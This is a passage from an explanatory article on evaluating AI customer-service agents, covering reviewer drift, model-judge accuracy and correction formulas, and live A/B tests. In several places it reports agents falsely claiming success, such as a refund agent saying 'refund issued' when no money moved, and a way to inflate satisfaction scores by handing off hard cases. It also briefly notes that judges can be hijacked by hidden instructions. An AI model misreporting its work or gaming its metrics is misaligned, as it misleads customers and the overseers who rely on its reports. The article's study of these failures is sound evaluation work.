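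The reviewers cost $7,806 a month, or roughly $13 per recording if that covered both the live interviews and the 910 test recordings they scored. Many companies could afford this, but not all would think it worth paying more than one reviewer to score the same recording. *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), on Husain's website hamel.dev, recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint a single expert as a "benevolent dictator" over quality. This avoids disagreements between reviewers and keeps the scores on one scale, but only while that person is available.

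The two recommendations conflict less than they first appear to. Reviewer A was close to being a single expert, and the correction was possible because A scored traces in every batch. The retailer could let its head of customer service set the standard and score traces in every batch, while a second clerk scores some of the same traces. That would take a few extra hours a month, and the clerk could take over while keeping new scores comparable with earlier ones.

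### How long the scores stay useful

Zara's scores also moved when the change log showed no release. The largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, seven weeks after the previous release. An unlogged settings change, an update by the model's supplier, or a different mix of applicants could have caused it. Imperfect adjustment may also explain a little of it, since B had just joined and the gap between the reviewers was at its narrowest.

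From these movements Zhang and Esposito estimated how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. In their model, uncertainty about the agent grows each week after the last batch. If P is the variance of the last estimate, q is the variance added each week, and D is the size of a change the company cares about, the uncertainty reaches D after:

weeks = (D² − P) / q

They set D at 0.20, which is how much the index improved around the April release. The weekly movement had a standard deviation of 0.086, and the last estimate was uncertain by roughly 0.05. This gives (0.20² − 0.05²) / 0.086², or about five weeks.

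The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval of one to 21 weeks. The formula also assumes gradual drift, but most of the unexplained movement came from the single jump in May. Without that jump, the scores between releases were consistent with an agent that wasn't changing. The safer conclusion is that Zara seems to have changed substantially at least once in five months, with no warning in the log.

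hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) gives a similar interval based on experience. It suggests reviewing at least 100 new traces every two to four weeks and after any major change, plus 10 to 20 unusual traces a week in between. The five-week estimate is compatible with that schedule but too loose to confirm it. A team with a stable agent and few changes could reasonably review less often.

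### Reviewers who change their standards

Traces scored by both reviewers can show how the two differ, but not whether both have changed in the same way. If A and B had both become stricter over the summer, Zara's actual improvement would be larger than the measured 0.53 standard deviations. If both had grown used to its quirks, the actual improvement would be smaller.

Reviewers' criteria can change as they grade, a problem Shankar and colleagues named "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). In their study, nine experienced practitioners graded a model's output with a tool that turned their grades into automatic checks. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. The practitioners added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing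 any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The grades then look consistent, but an automatic check built from them would apply a standard the reviewer no longer holds.

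The participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, and most were working on a task the researchers had given them, so it isn't surprising that their standards were unsettled. Shankar and colleagues doubted that more time would have fixed this, because participants had changed their criteria in response to what the model produced. A new model will make new kinds of mistakes, so reviewers will have to decide again what is acceptable. The retailer's written refund policy should limit the drift on questions such as eligibility, but no policy covers how apologetic a reply should be.

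Some drift in reviewers' standards is an improvement. If the head of customer service realizes after reading thirty traces that the agent should never promise a delivery date for a refund, the team should add that rule and regrade the earlier traces. Drift is harmful when nobody notices or records it, because the team will mistake it for a change in the agent.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found such a change on a much larger scale. They analyzed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose one, call it a tie, or vote that both are bad. The votes were cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had stayed the same throughout. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period, and their share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

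The rise was at least as large (1.90 points a month) among repeat voters, whom the researchers tracked by network address, so a change in who voted doesn't explain it. New voters were also harsher from their first recorded vote than earlier newcomers had been. Harder questions could be part of the cause, since the rise was smaller (1.30 points a month) for easy questions in English and the data did not include the questions themselves. Most likely, people had used better models elsewhere and come to expect more.

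Votes about which answer was better stayed consistent through 2024. The stronger model in a pair won the same share of decisive votes all year, even as voters rejected both answers more often. To find out whether a new version is an improvement, a team should therefore have reviewers compare it side by side with the old one, without saying which is which, rather than compare this month's pass rate with an earlier month's.

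If the team needs to track a pass rate over time, it can measure the drift with examples that never change. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from other pairs of models and subtracted it, which cut the average trend for a model's own pairs from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) made the same kind of correction for individual reviewers. People rated research ideas in two waves, with one control idea in both. If someone gave the control idea a 7 the first time and a 6 the second, the correction adds one point to that person's other second-wave ratings.

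The retailer could mix the same 30 old traces, unmarked, into every review. If the head of customer service passes 24 of them in March and only 18 in September, the standard has tightened. This also works with a single reviewer, although someone who remembers the traces may repeat their earlier verdicts.

### Is a vibe check good enough?

Many teams do nothing this systematic. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025 who were building products on existing language models, such as chatbots, legal search tools and a creative-writing assistant. From the interviews they drew up a list of ten evaluation practices:

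| Practice | People, of 19 | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vibe checks | 12 | trying to provoke errors before measuring anything |
| User feedback | 17 | watching people think aloud as they use the product |
| Expert evaluation | 15 | lawyers checking legal accuracy |
| Automated tests | 13 | checking that an answer matches its source documents |
| Extracting criteria | 14 | defining "useful" as saving money or improving quality |
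| Choosing metrics | 14 | picking one score that managers can understand |
| Building reusable tools | 11 | an internal testing platform |
| Agreeing on goals | 13 | a workshop on what a term means |
| Documenting methods | 6 | a shared library of prompts |
| Arguing for evaluation | 10 | making the case for more funding |

Some vibe checks were quite organized. The designer of the writing assistant ran the same prompts for different characters, read the replies aloud, and gave each a mark in a large spreadsheet, but still described the result as "based on vibes".

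The most common difficulty, which 17 of the 19 participants described, was knowing what to do with the results. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the "results-actionability gap". One team learned from a tester that its chatbot seemed patronizing, but didn't know whether to change the prompt, the persona or the length of the replies. Another participant asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5 for how well answers matched their sources, and the best reply the team had was "we'll monitor for trends". When a product combines a model, a prompt and a search system, a low score doesn't show which one to fix.

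Error analysis should narrow this gap, because a note such as "paid before checking eligibility" identifies the step that failed, which a score of 0.5 doesn't. But the note doesn't show whether the prompt, the tool or the model caused the failure. Van der Maden and colleagues suggest changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. They also recommend that, before building each part, teams work out how it is likely to fail and what they could adjust if it did. Somebody also has to act on the findings. At micro1, reviewers produced scores about every two weeks, but the live agent changed only three times in five months, and no entry in the change log mentions an evaluation finding.

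Researchers disagree about whether teams should stop using vibe checks. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues studied people working on text generation before the current boom and described them as being in an "in-between phase", using every metric they could find. Nahar and colleagues similarly treated Microsoft's heavy manual testing as a burden. On this view, teams use informal judgment until better measures are available.

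Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal judgment suits the technology. Public benchmarks are little help when general-purpose models do specialized jobs. Outputs vary, and users can reasonably disagree about which ones are good. Teams often can't tell from familiar metrics what to do next, and new evaluation software takes more time to learn than a busy team can spare. They also point out that manual testing has persisted across research groups, Microsoft and small companies, and conclude that it should be supported rather than replaced.

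The persistence of informal judgment is weak evidence for this, since all three studies took place while the tools were immature, and people may rely on a poor method because they have no better one. Many participants were also trying to become more systematic, and one called the team's methods "not at all scientific". Van der Maden and colleagues call this effort a "formalization journey" and say only that informal judgment may not be purely transitional, so the two views differ less than they seem to.

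Zara provides better evidence that overall judgment can catch what a checklist misses. In May and June 2026, a test version of the agent got much worse. The reviewers' overall rating fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, but the average of the nine checklist parts barely moved, so the checklist did not cover what the reviewers disliked. This supports keeping human judgment, though not leaving it informal. The drop was visible because nearly all the scores came from one reviewer, who had rated dozens of recordings on the same scale for weeks.

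A typical vibe check has none of this. Someone who tries the refund agent ten times has a 40% chance of seeing a failure that affects 5% of requests. If they also built the agent, they may type the kind of request it was designed to handle. The retailer could still record reviewers' overall impressions by adding a score out of 10 to its review form. If that score falls while the checklist results stay the same, the reviewers should read more traces to find out what the checklist is missing.

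## When can a model judge's scores be trusted?

The retailer's reviewers can read a few hundred traces a week, while a model judge can read all 10,000. About half of the surveyed teams use such judges. A judge's reliability depends on how often it passes bad runs and fails good ones. A team has to measure those rates on its own runs, because they vary with the task, the judge's instructions and the agent that produced the traces.

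### What the judge reads

In the kettle case, the judge needs the whole trace to find the card error at step 5. If the payment call had returned no error but no money had moved, the trace wouldn't show the failure, and code would have to add the entry from the payment records to the judge's prompt.

Giving a judge more material from a run improves its accuracy only up to a point. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs by agents operating phone apps, had graduate students label each one a success or failure, and varied what the judge received. Showing 48 screenshots from across the run instead of just the last one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the judge's model. A judge that sees only the last screen can miss work the agent finished earlier. But with the same total number of pixels, 192 tiny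 screenshots gave worse results than 12 larger ones, and adding a text listing of everything on the screen made little difference.

For the refund agent, it would be sensible to give the judge the customer's messages, the policy, each tool call with its result, the final reply and the payment record.

### One question at a time

A rubric such as "handled the refund well" leaves "well" open to interpretation, so the judge may apply a different standard to each trace. "Does the reply claim a refund that the payment record doesn't show?" leaves much less room for interpretation. Anthropic recommends a clear rubric and a separate judge for each quality, so that a warm apology can't raise the honesty score. This multiplies the number of calls, so scoring 10,000 requests a week on four questions takes 40,000 calls.

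Narrow questions also produce high agreement figures. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, a judge agreed with people on 95.7% of individual rubric criteria across 100 runs. Its accuracy on whole runs can be lower. If a run has to satisfy five criteria and the judge's errors are independent, the judge will get all five right only about 80% of the time (0.957^5).

A team also has to choose between pass/fail verdicts and a scale. Pass/fail verdicts are easier to check because each one is either right or wrong. With a scale from 1 to 5, someone must decide whether a 3 is good enough to release, and reviewers who agree that a reply was acceptable may still disagree about whether it deserved a 3 or a 4. Scales are more useful for tracking partial progress, such as when an agent identifies the customer and finds the order but can't complete the refund.

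Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, which discourages it from inventing a reason for a verdict. If a decision under the retailer's policy depends on a photograph the judge never received, "Unknown" is the correct answer. The team then needs to count these answers, because a judge that is 95% accurate on the runs it decides but leaves a fifth undecided has probably skipped the hard ones. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the share of cases decided alongside the accuracy.

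### Checking the judge against people

To validate the judge, an expert labels a set of traces pass or fail without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team uses some of these traces to write the rubric and supply examples for the prompt, and holds out the rest until the judge is finished. The team then measures the judge's agreement with the expert on the held-out traces, because a prompt revised until it matches a set of labels will agree well with those labels whether or not it works on new runs.

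Two rates describe its errors:

true positive rate (TPR) = good runs that the judge passes / all good runs

true negative rate (TNR) = bad runs that the judge fails / all bad runs

Many teams report raw agreement instead, which is misleading when most runs are good. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, includes a judge that checks whether the simulated user behaved properly. A person labeled 100 runs and found the user's behavior acceptable in 90. The judge agreed with the person on 77 runs, but it would have agreed on 90 if it had simply passed every run. It passed 73 of the 90 good runs (a TPR of 81%), so it must have caught only four of the ten bad ones (a TNR of 40%).

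Cohen's kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and here it was 0.14. A low kappa shows that there is a problem but not which kind of error caused it, so the two rates are more useful to a team that wants to fix its judge.

The retailer will find TNR especially hard to measure. If 3% of refund requests go wrong, 200 random traces will contain about six failures. A judge that catches four of them has an estimated TNR of 67%, but the true figure could be between about 30% and 90%. The team can add failures from complaints and old test runs, provided they resemble those it expects in live use.

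A team can also use the judge's verdicts to choose which traces people rescore. *CUA-Universe* (2026), a training and test environment for computer-using agents, had people rescore 480 runs that its judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected. They found that 475 of the accepted runs and 25 of the rejected runs were full successes. These counts estimate how often each verdict is right, which depends on the share of runs that are good. The team can estimate the judge's true positive and true negative rates only after weighting the counts by how often the judge accepts and rejects runs in practice.

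### Correcting the pass rate

The runs that a judge passes are a mixture of good runs and bad ones it missed:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × TPR + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula for correcting a judge's pass rate to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good runs (a TPR of 0.95), fails 60% of bad runs (a TNR of 0.60), and passes 73% of all runs. The corrected pass rate is (0.73 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or 60%. The judge's rate is 13 points too high because it passed more bad runs than it failed good ones.

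This judge overstates the pass rate of any agent whose true rate is below about 89% and understates it above that. If the refund agent handles 97% of its 10,000 requests correctly, the judge will pass about 93%. It will flag 180 real failures and 485 correct runs, and it will miss another 120 failures. The retailer can use the formula to recover the 97%, but not to identify which of the 665 flagged runs are real failures.

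Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the two rates as well as in the pass rate. If the judge scores n runs and people have labeled m₁ good runs and m₀ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate θ is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

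where p is the observed pass rate. Having the judge score more runs shrinks only the first term. In the 60% example, labels for 100 good and 100 bad runs give a 95% interval of about ±8 points. The same 200 labels split into 190 good runs and ten bad ones give about ±22 points, however many runs the judge scores.

The formula also becomes unreliable when its denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, is small. For the judge of simulated users, the denominator is only 0.21, so the formula magnifies any error in the inputs nearly fivefold. When the denominator is zero, the verdicts carry no information and the formula is undefined.

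The expert's labels could estimate the pass rate without the judge if the labeled runs were a random sample. Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a judge's scores gives a more precise estimate than using the labels alone. If the judge's TPR and TNR are both 90%, correction is more precise only for agents whose true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. If both are 95%, the range is about 6% to 94%. The retailer's agent, at 97%, is outside both ranges, so 200 random labels would estimate its success rate more precisely on their own than if they were used to correct the judge's scores. The judge is still valuable for finding failures.

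### When the error rates change

The formula assumes that the judge has the same TPR and TNR on new runs as on the labeled ones. The share of good runs can differ between the two sets, so a team may deliberately collect extra failures to label.

This assumption can fail when the agent changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) points out that a judge reads traces, which differ between agents. Suppose the retailer measured the rates of 0.95 and 0.60 on its old agent. A new agent takes more steps, and the judge recognizes only 85% of its good runs. If the new agent's true pass rate is 60%, the judge will pass 67% of runs and the formula will give an estimate of 49%, so the retailer might abandon the new agent because its traces were harder to read.

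Model judges seem to miss many more successes in long agent runs than in short ones. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web-agent runs in which three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of traces, but only 18% to 48% in the longest traces or those that hit a step limit. They did not rerun that analysis, and length may not be the cause, since long runs may differ from short ones in other ways.

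Comparing two agents is even riskier, because a judge's accuracy can differ between them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), judges graded two models' answers to exam questions. On biology, one judge had a TPR + TNR − 1 of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Applying the same correction to both models made the better one look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. Exam answers are simpler than agent traces, so there is little reason to expect the problem to be smaller with agents. A team that compares two versions of an agent should label some runs from each.

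Ameur and colleagues recommend a continuing random audit. The deployment team uses each run's trace and the judge's verdict to predict how likely the run is to be good. A person then labels a random subset of runs, each selected with a known probability. To estimate the share of good runs, the team adds up the predictions for all runs. For each audited run, it also adds the label minus the prediction, divided by that run's probability of selection. It then divides the total by the number of runs. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, because the audited runs are selected at random.

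In a partly simulated test with four agents, the fixed correction was wrong by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. The bias of the audited estimate stayed below 0.3 points. The simulation includes, by design, the problem that the audited estimate solves, so it shows how bad the fixed correction can be rather than how bad it usually is.

### How accurate judges have been on agent traces

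*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), the most influential early test, compared the verdicts of 12 model judges with labels from six experts on 1,302 web-agent runs. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, recognized 83% of the successful runs, but only 69.8% of the runs it passed had actually succeeded. Judges were far worse at spotting side effects, such as an agent buying something the user hadn't asked for. When a GPT-4o mini judge reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time.

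The benchmarks' own code graders had the opposite problem. Their precision was 84%, but they marked only 56% of successful runs as successful. One rejected a full sentence that correctly named Acadia National Park because it accepted only the park's name with no other text. So replacing a poorly designed model judge with code that is also poorly designed may only exchange one kind of error for another.

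Finding where a run went wrong is harder than deciding whether it failed. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), experts marked 841 errors in 148 traces of research and programming agents. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% when it had to give both the type and the location of each error. The researchers work at Patronus AI, which sells evaluation tools and benefits if general models look inadequate. They also gave the programming agent extra restrictions to provoke mistakes. Much better models are available now, but a team should still check a judge's explanations separately from its verdicts.

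Wang and colleagues tested six judge designs with five models each, and accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. A plain design with brief instructions and 48 screenshots was the most accurate with three of the models and within 1.2 points of the best with the other two. With GPT-5-mini, it used 3,500 tokens per run, compared with 21,900 for one of the more elaborate designs. The human annotators agreed with each other 88.4% of the time before they discussed their disagreements, so the best judges were not obviously less consistent than one careful person.

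GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL tended to make opposite errors as judges. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five judge designs misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 such runs were successes that the judges had marked as failures. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were failures that the judges had marked as successes, and in these the agent had often ignored a condition such as "nearest" or completed only part of the task. A team that changes its judge's model could therefore see its pass rate rise without any change in the agent, so it needs to measure again how often the judge passes failed runs and fails successful ones.

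Recent results include some much higher figures:

| Study | Runs checked by people | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lù and colleagues, April 2025 | 1,302 on the web | at most 70% of passed runs were good |
| Deshpande and colleagues, May 2025 | 148, with 841 errors | 11% on naming and locating errors |
| *MM-ToolSandBox*, July 2026 | 100 with images and tools | 73% of good runs passed, 96% of bad runs failed |
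| Wang and colleagues, August 2026 | 931 on phones | 76% to 91% accuracy |
| *CUA-Universe*, September 2026 | 960 on computers | 97% agreement after reweighting |
| *iPrefBench*, October 2026 | 100 on phones | 95.7% agreement on single criteria |

Better models probably explain part of the difference between the 2025 and late 2026 figures, but the rows measure different quantities on different tasks. The two highest figures also come from teams checking judges they had built for their own benchmarks. A deployment team with a careful rubric is in roughly the same position, so figures in the nineties are achievable, but a team can't use these results to predict how its own judge will perform.

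The same caution applies to small judge models that companies tune for grading and sell as a cheaper replacement for a general model. A vendor's accuracy claim covers only the vendor's test data. Wang and colleagues tested a small judge that its developers had tuned on web-agent runs, and it was less accurate on phone runs than every other judge they tested. A small judge may save money, but a team should test it on the team's own held-out traces before paying for it.

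### Biases

For agents, the most worrying bias is that judges tend to accept the agent's account of what it did. In one run that Lù and colleagues describe, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but declared success. The judge repeated the claim in its explanation and passed the run. The refund agent's "refund issued" message was the same kind of false claim.

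Wang and colleagues found that showing the judge the agent's reasoning raised accuracy by about 1.6 points with GPT-5-mini and made no difference with Qwen2.5-VL. The reasoning can explain why an odd-looking step made sense. Instead of hiding it, it is probably better to label it as the agent's unverified account and require the judge to cite a tool result or a record for every action it credits.

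Research on chat answers has found that judges favor longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers from their own model. These biases don't all apply in the same way to traces. With long traces, the larger danger seems to be that judges overlook successes, as in the analysis that Ameur and colleagues cite. Position matters only when a judge compares two runs, and in most studies of traces the judge scores one run at a time. A team that uses comparisons can have the judge assess each pair in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie.

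Wang and colleagues tested whether judges favor agents from their own model family. The Qwen judges wrongly passed a Qwen agent's failed runs 8.8 percentage points less often than the comparison with other judges and agents would predict. GPT-5-mini wrongly passed failed runs by an agent from its own family 2.1 points more often than predicted, a difference well within chance. Two families are too few to rule out the bias. A team can avoid this possible bias by using a judge from a different developer than the agent's, if that judge does as well on the held-out traces.

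### Judges that gather their own evidence

A judge can also be an agent with its own tools. It can query the payment records, run code or open the file that the agent being judged reported writing, instead of relying on what the team pasted into its prompt. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps with 516 labeled runs involving web research, files, databases and office documents. For the file, database and office tasks, the benchmark recreated each run's final state so that the judge could inspect it.

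Giving judges tools raised their F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of good runs recognized. GPT-5-mini rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but only 1.8 on databases, probably because a record of mouse clicks doesn't show what the slide looks like afterward, whereas a database trace already contains most query results. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without any tools, above GPT-5-mini with them, so switching to a better model can help as much as building a tool-using judge. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5-mini did best at its medium reasoning setting and slightly worse at high.

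The survey by You and colleagues covers judges that use tools, plan their checks, keep notes or debate with one another. It compares five such judges with three ordinary reasoning judges on three public tests and finds no consistent advantage for either group. On RM-Bench, one tool-using judge scored 83.7, about ten points above the best ordinary judge, but the other four scored below all three ordinary ones. On JudgeBench, the best ordinary judge was narrowly ahead, at 67.7 to 66.7.

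In those tests, the judge picks the better of two written answers, so there is often little outside evidence to find. The models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters. The results are therefore little help in deciding whether a strong model should check a payment record, but they suggest that adding tools or debate is wasted effort when the text given to the judge contains everything it needs.

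Zhou and colleagues, the Amazon Web Services team that automated the writing of evaluations, compared the results with a judge that could use tools. The judge opened the files, read the plans and inspected the code. It chose the same overall winner as human experts in 39 of 40 cases, but it matched them only half the time on which plan was better. Across all five questions, it matched 75% of the experts' judgments. But the experts had preferred one system about 80% of the time, so a judge that always chose that system would have done at least as well.

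Judges that use tools can check the wrong claim, misread a tool's output, or store a mistake in memory and reuse it in later cases (You et al.). A judge with access to live systems can also follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it inspects, so the retailer should give it read-only access. The retailer may not need such a judge to check the refund, since code can look up the payment more cheaply.

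### Sending uncertain cases to experts

The insurance and cloud-operations teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed sent experts the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the others. If the retailer's judge is unsure about 500 of 10,000 runs a week, a clerk can read them all in 25 hours.

Routing works only if the judge's confidence is low on the runs it is likely to get wrong. If the judge passes the false "refund issued" messages with high confidence, none of them will reach the clerk, who will correct every mistake in the queue and reasonably conclude that the system works.

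A confidence score can come from the model's own estimate or from agreement among several verdicts, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. If a judge is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of trace, the majority of three independent calls is right 97% of the time. If it is right only 30% of the time, as may happen with very long traces, the majority is right 22% of the time. Repeated calls make the judge more consistent even when it is wrong. Using two different models helps somewhat, but in tests by Wang and colleagues, 22 of the hardest runs were misjudged by most designs with both GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL, and 17 of those were failures that the judges had passed.

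The random sample of confident cases reveals the problem. If the judge's average confidence is 98% on the runs it keeps, 200 audited runs should contain about four wrong verdicts. If the clerk finds 15, the scores are inflated, and the retailer should fix the judge or send more runs to the clerk.

Ameur and colleagues give a rule for allocating the expert's time among runs. If m is the estimated probability that a run is good, the chance of auditing it should be proportional to √(m(1 − m)), with a minimum for every run. The expert is then about 3.6 times as likely to audit a run with m = 0.5 as one with m = 0.98, unless the minimum raises the second run's chance.

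The rule does little to make the pass-rate estimate more precise. In the simulation, giving every run an equal chance of being audited produced a variance only 7.7% higher than the best possible allocation. The retailer could therefore choose runs to audit at random, with equal probability, and use the judge's confidence only to decide which customers' refunds a clerk should recheck.

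## What can live users and experiments tell a team?

A model judge can check whether the refund agent followed policy, but the trace ends with the conversation. It doesn't show whether the $64 reached the customer, or whether the customer had to write again the next day. To find out, the team needs evidence from live use, such as users' opinions, their behavior, and business results like refunds paid and tickets reopened.

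### Ratings, behavior and results

Most users never give explicit feedback, such as ratings or complaints. In a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online shopping company, customers rated 17% of chats (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). In a test at the company T-Tech, they rated 9% to 10% of conversations (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*). Anthropic warns that the users who do respond are self-selected, tend to report severe problems, and rarely explain what went wrong.

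Users can also rate an agent too early. The customer with the cracked kettle might read the false refund message and give five stars before learning that no money is coming.

A team can raise its agent's ratings without improving the agent. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's satisfaction score rises if it passes hard cases and frustrated customers to human staff. Suppose the refund agent satisfies 90% of customers with ordinary requests and 40% of those with difficult ones, and a fifth of requests are difficult. Its average is 80%. If it hands over every difficult request, its average rises to 90%, although it serves no customer better than before. The retailer can avoid this by averaging over every customer who started with the agent, including those it handed over.

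Implicit signals, such as rephrased questions, edits, abandoned conversations and requests for a person, cover far more users because software records them automatically. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026), a study of an agent that designs app screens, used a language model to flag follow-up messages that asked for corrections, and counted how often users exported a design. An export is fairly good evidence of success, because the user took the work away to use it. Silence is harder to interpret, because a customer who stops replying may have got what they wanted or given up.

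Some success measures count customers who gave up as well as those whose problems were solved. For an earlier T-Tech system, *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) counted a session as automated if it finished without an operator's help, even if the customer never answered the last message. A later message started a new session, so someone who gave up in the evening and tried again in the morning could produce two automated sessions and no solution. As well as this rate, the researchers used grades from operators who didn't know which system had produced the results.

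Business results are closest to what the retailer cares about, but they also miss some dissatisfied customers. A count of reopened tickets, for example, leaves out customers who ask their card company to reverse the charge or who start shopping elsewhere. Results also depend on much besides the agent. A bad batch of kettles will increase refund requests whichever version of the agent is running.

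### Running an A/B test

An A/B test deals with the bad batch by running the old and new versions at the same time on randomly chosen users. The team should assign customers rather than conversations, so that nobody sees both versions. The design-agent study sorted users into 1,000 buckets by ID and gave 100 buckets to each version, which kept people in the same group on every visit. Midway through, the product switched to a newer model, which would have spoiled a before-and-after comparison. An A/B test can still compare two groups in this case because both went through the same change.

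Before the test, the team chooses a target measure and some guardrails, measures that must not get worse. The retailer might aim to resolve more requests while watching for wrongly paid refunds. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) used accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions as guardrails, in case a model reached its target by offering less useful code or interrupting developers more often. When an early version lowered the number of accepted suggestions, the Copilot team trained the model further on completing code.

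Afterward, the team checks the group sizes. If the retailer split 10,000 customers evenly but has records for 5,300 in one group and 4,700 in the other, something went wrong. The new version might be crashing before it saves some conversations, and the missing conversations would then mostly be failures.

Measuring many things at once also makes false alarms more likely. The Copilot team calculated its p-values without adjusting for the number of measures or candidate models. With ten independent measures and no real differences, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Stopping as soon as a result looks significant also raises the false-alarm rate, from 5% to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks.

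### How many conversations a test needs

If p₁ and p₂ are the resolution rates of the two versions, the number of conversations needed in each arm (each group) is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power). To detect a rise from 70% to 73%, the team needs about 3,550 conversations in each arm.

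With 10,000 requests a week, the retailer has enough data within five days, though it should run the test for at least a full week because weekend customers may differ. A team with 200 conversations a week would need 36 weeks, and by then its provider may well have replaced the model. In four weeks, that team could reliably detect only a change of about nine points or more. Reading all 200 conversations would take ten hours a week at three minutes each, and is probably a better use of the team's time.

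Even the retailer can have too little data. If only 10% of customers leave a rating, detecting the same rise in the share who are satisfied takes 71,000 conversations, or about seven weeks. Confirming that the mistake rate fell from 3% to 2% takes about 3,800 requests in each arm, and someone has to identify the mistakes, which takes about 380 hours if they read every trace.

### Starting with 1% of users

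Teams usually release a new version in stages. At Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, Gupta and colleagues started each version of a card-delivery agent at 1% of traffic and then increased its share. They recommend watching satisfaction, errors and handovers to people during the first stage.

For the retailer, 1% is 100 requests a week. That is far too few to detect a three-point change, and a rare failure may not appear, as with a spot check of 100 traces. This stage mainly limits damage. If the new version pays every late claim, the retailer loses money on 1% of those claims before someone notices. After a week or two without problems, the retailer can send half of its traffic to the new version and run the A/B test.

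The team should decide in advance what will make it roll the agent back. Borovkov and colleagues divided T-Tech's traffic by type of issue and monitored each type. If quality fell for one type, the system went back to suggesting replies to operators on those cases instead of acting alone. The retailer could do the same for gift cards and keep the agent running on everything else.

### A support agent at T-Tech

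Stoianov and colleagues report one of the most detailed live tests of an agent so far. T-Tech's earlier bot answered questions about the company's referral program by following 20 scripted scenarios. The new agent, based on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, looks up program rules and customer records before answering, but can't change anything. For eight days, T-Tech assigned 45% of eligible traffic to each system, giving each about 17,500 conversations.

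| Measure | Old bot | New agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed without an operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer asked for an operator | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Customer wrote again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Customer wrote again within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| At least one error, according to experts | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Average satisfaction score | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Negative ratings | 18.8% | 20.4% |

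Operators also spent 30% less time per customer. Most of the evidence favors the agent, and the expert review is especially persuasive because the reviewers didn't know which system they were grading. The share of negative ratings was 1.6 points higher with the agent, but with fewer than 1,800 ratings in each arm, the margin of error is nearly three points, so customers may not have liked the agent any less.

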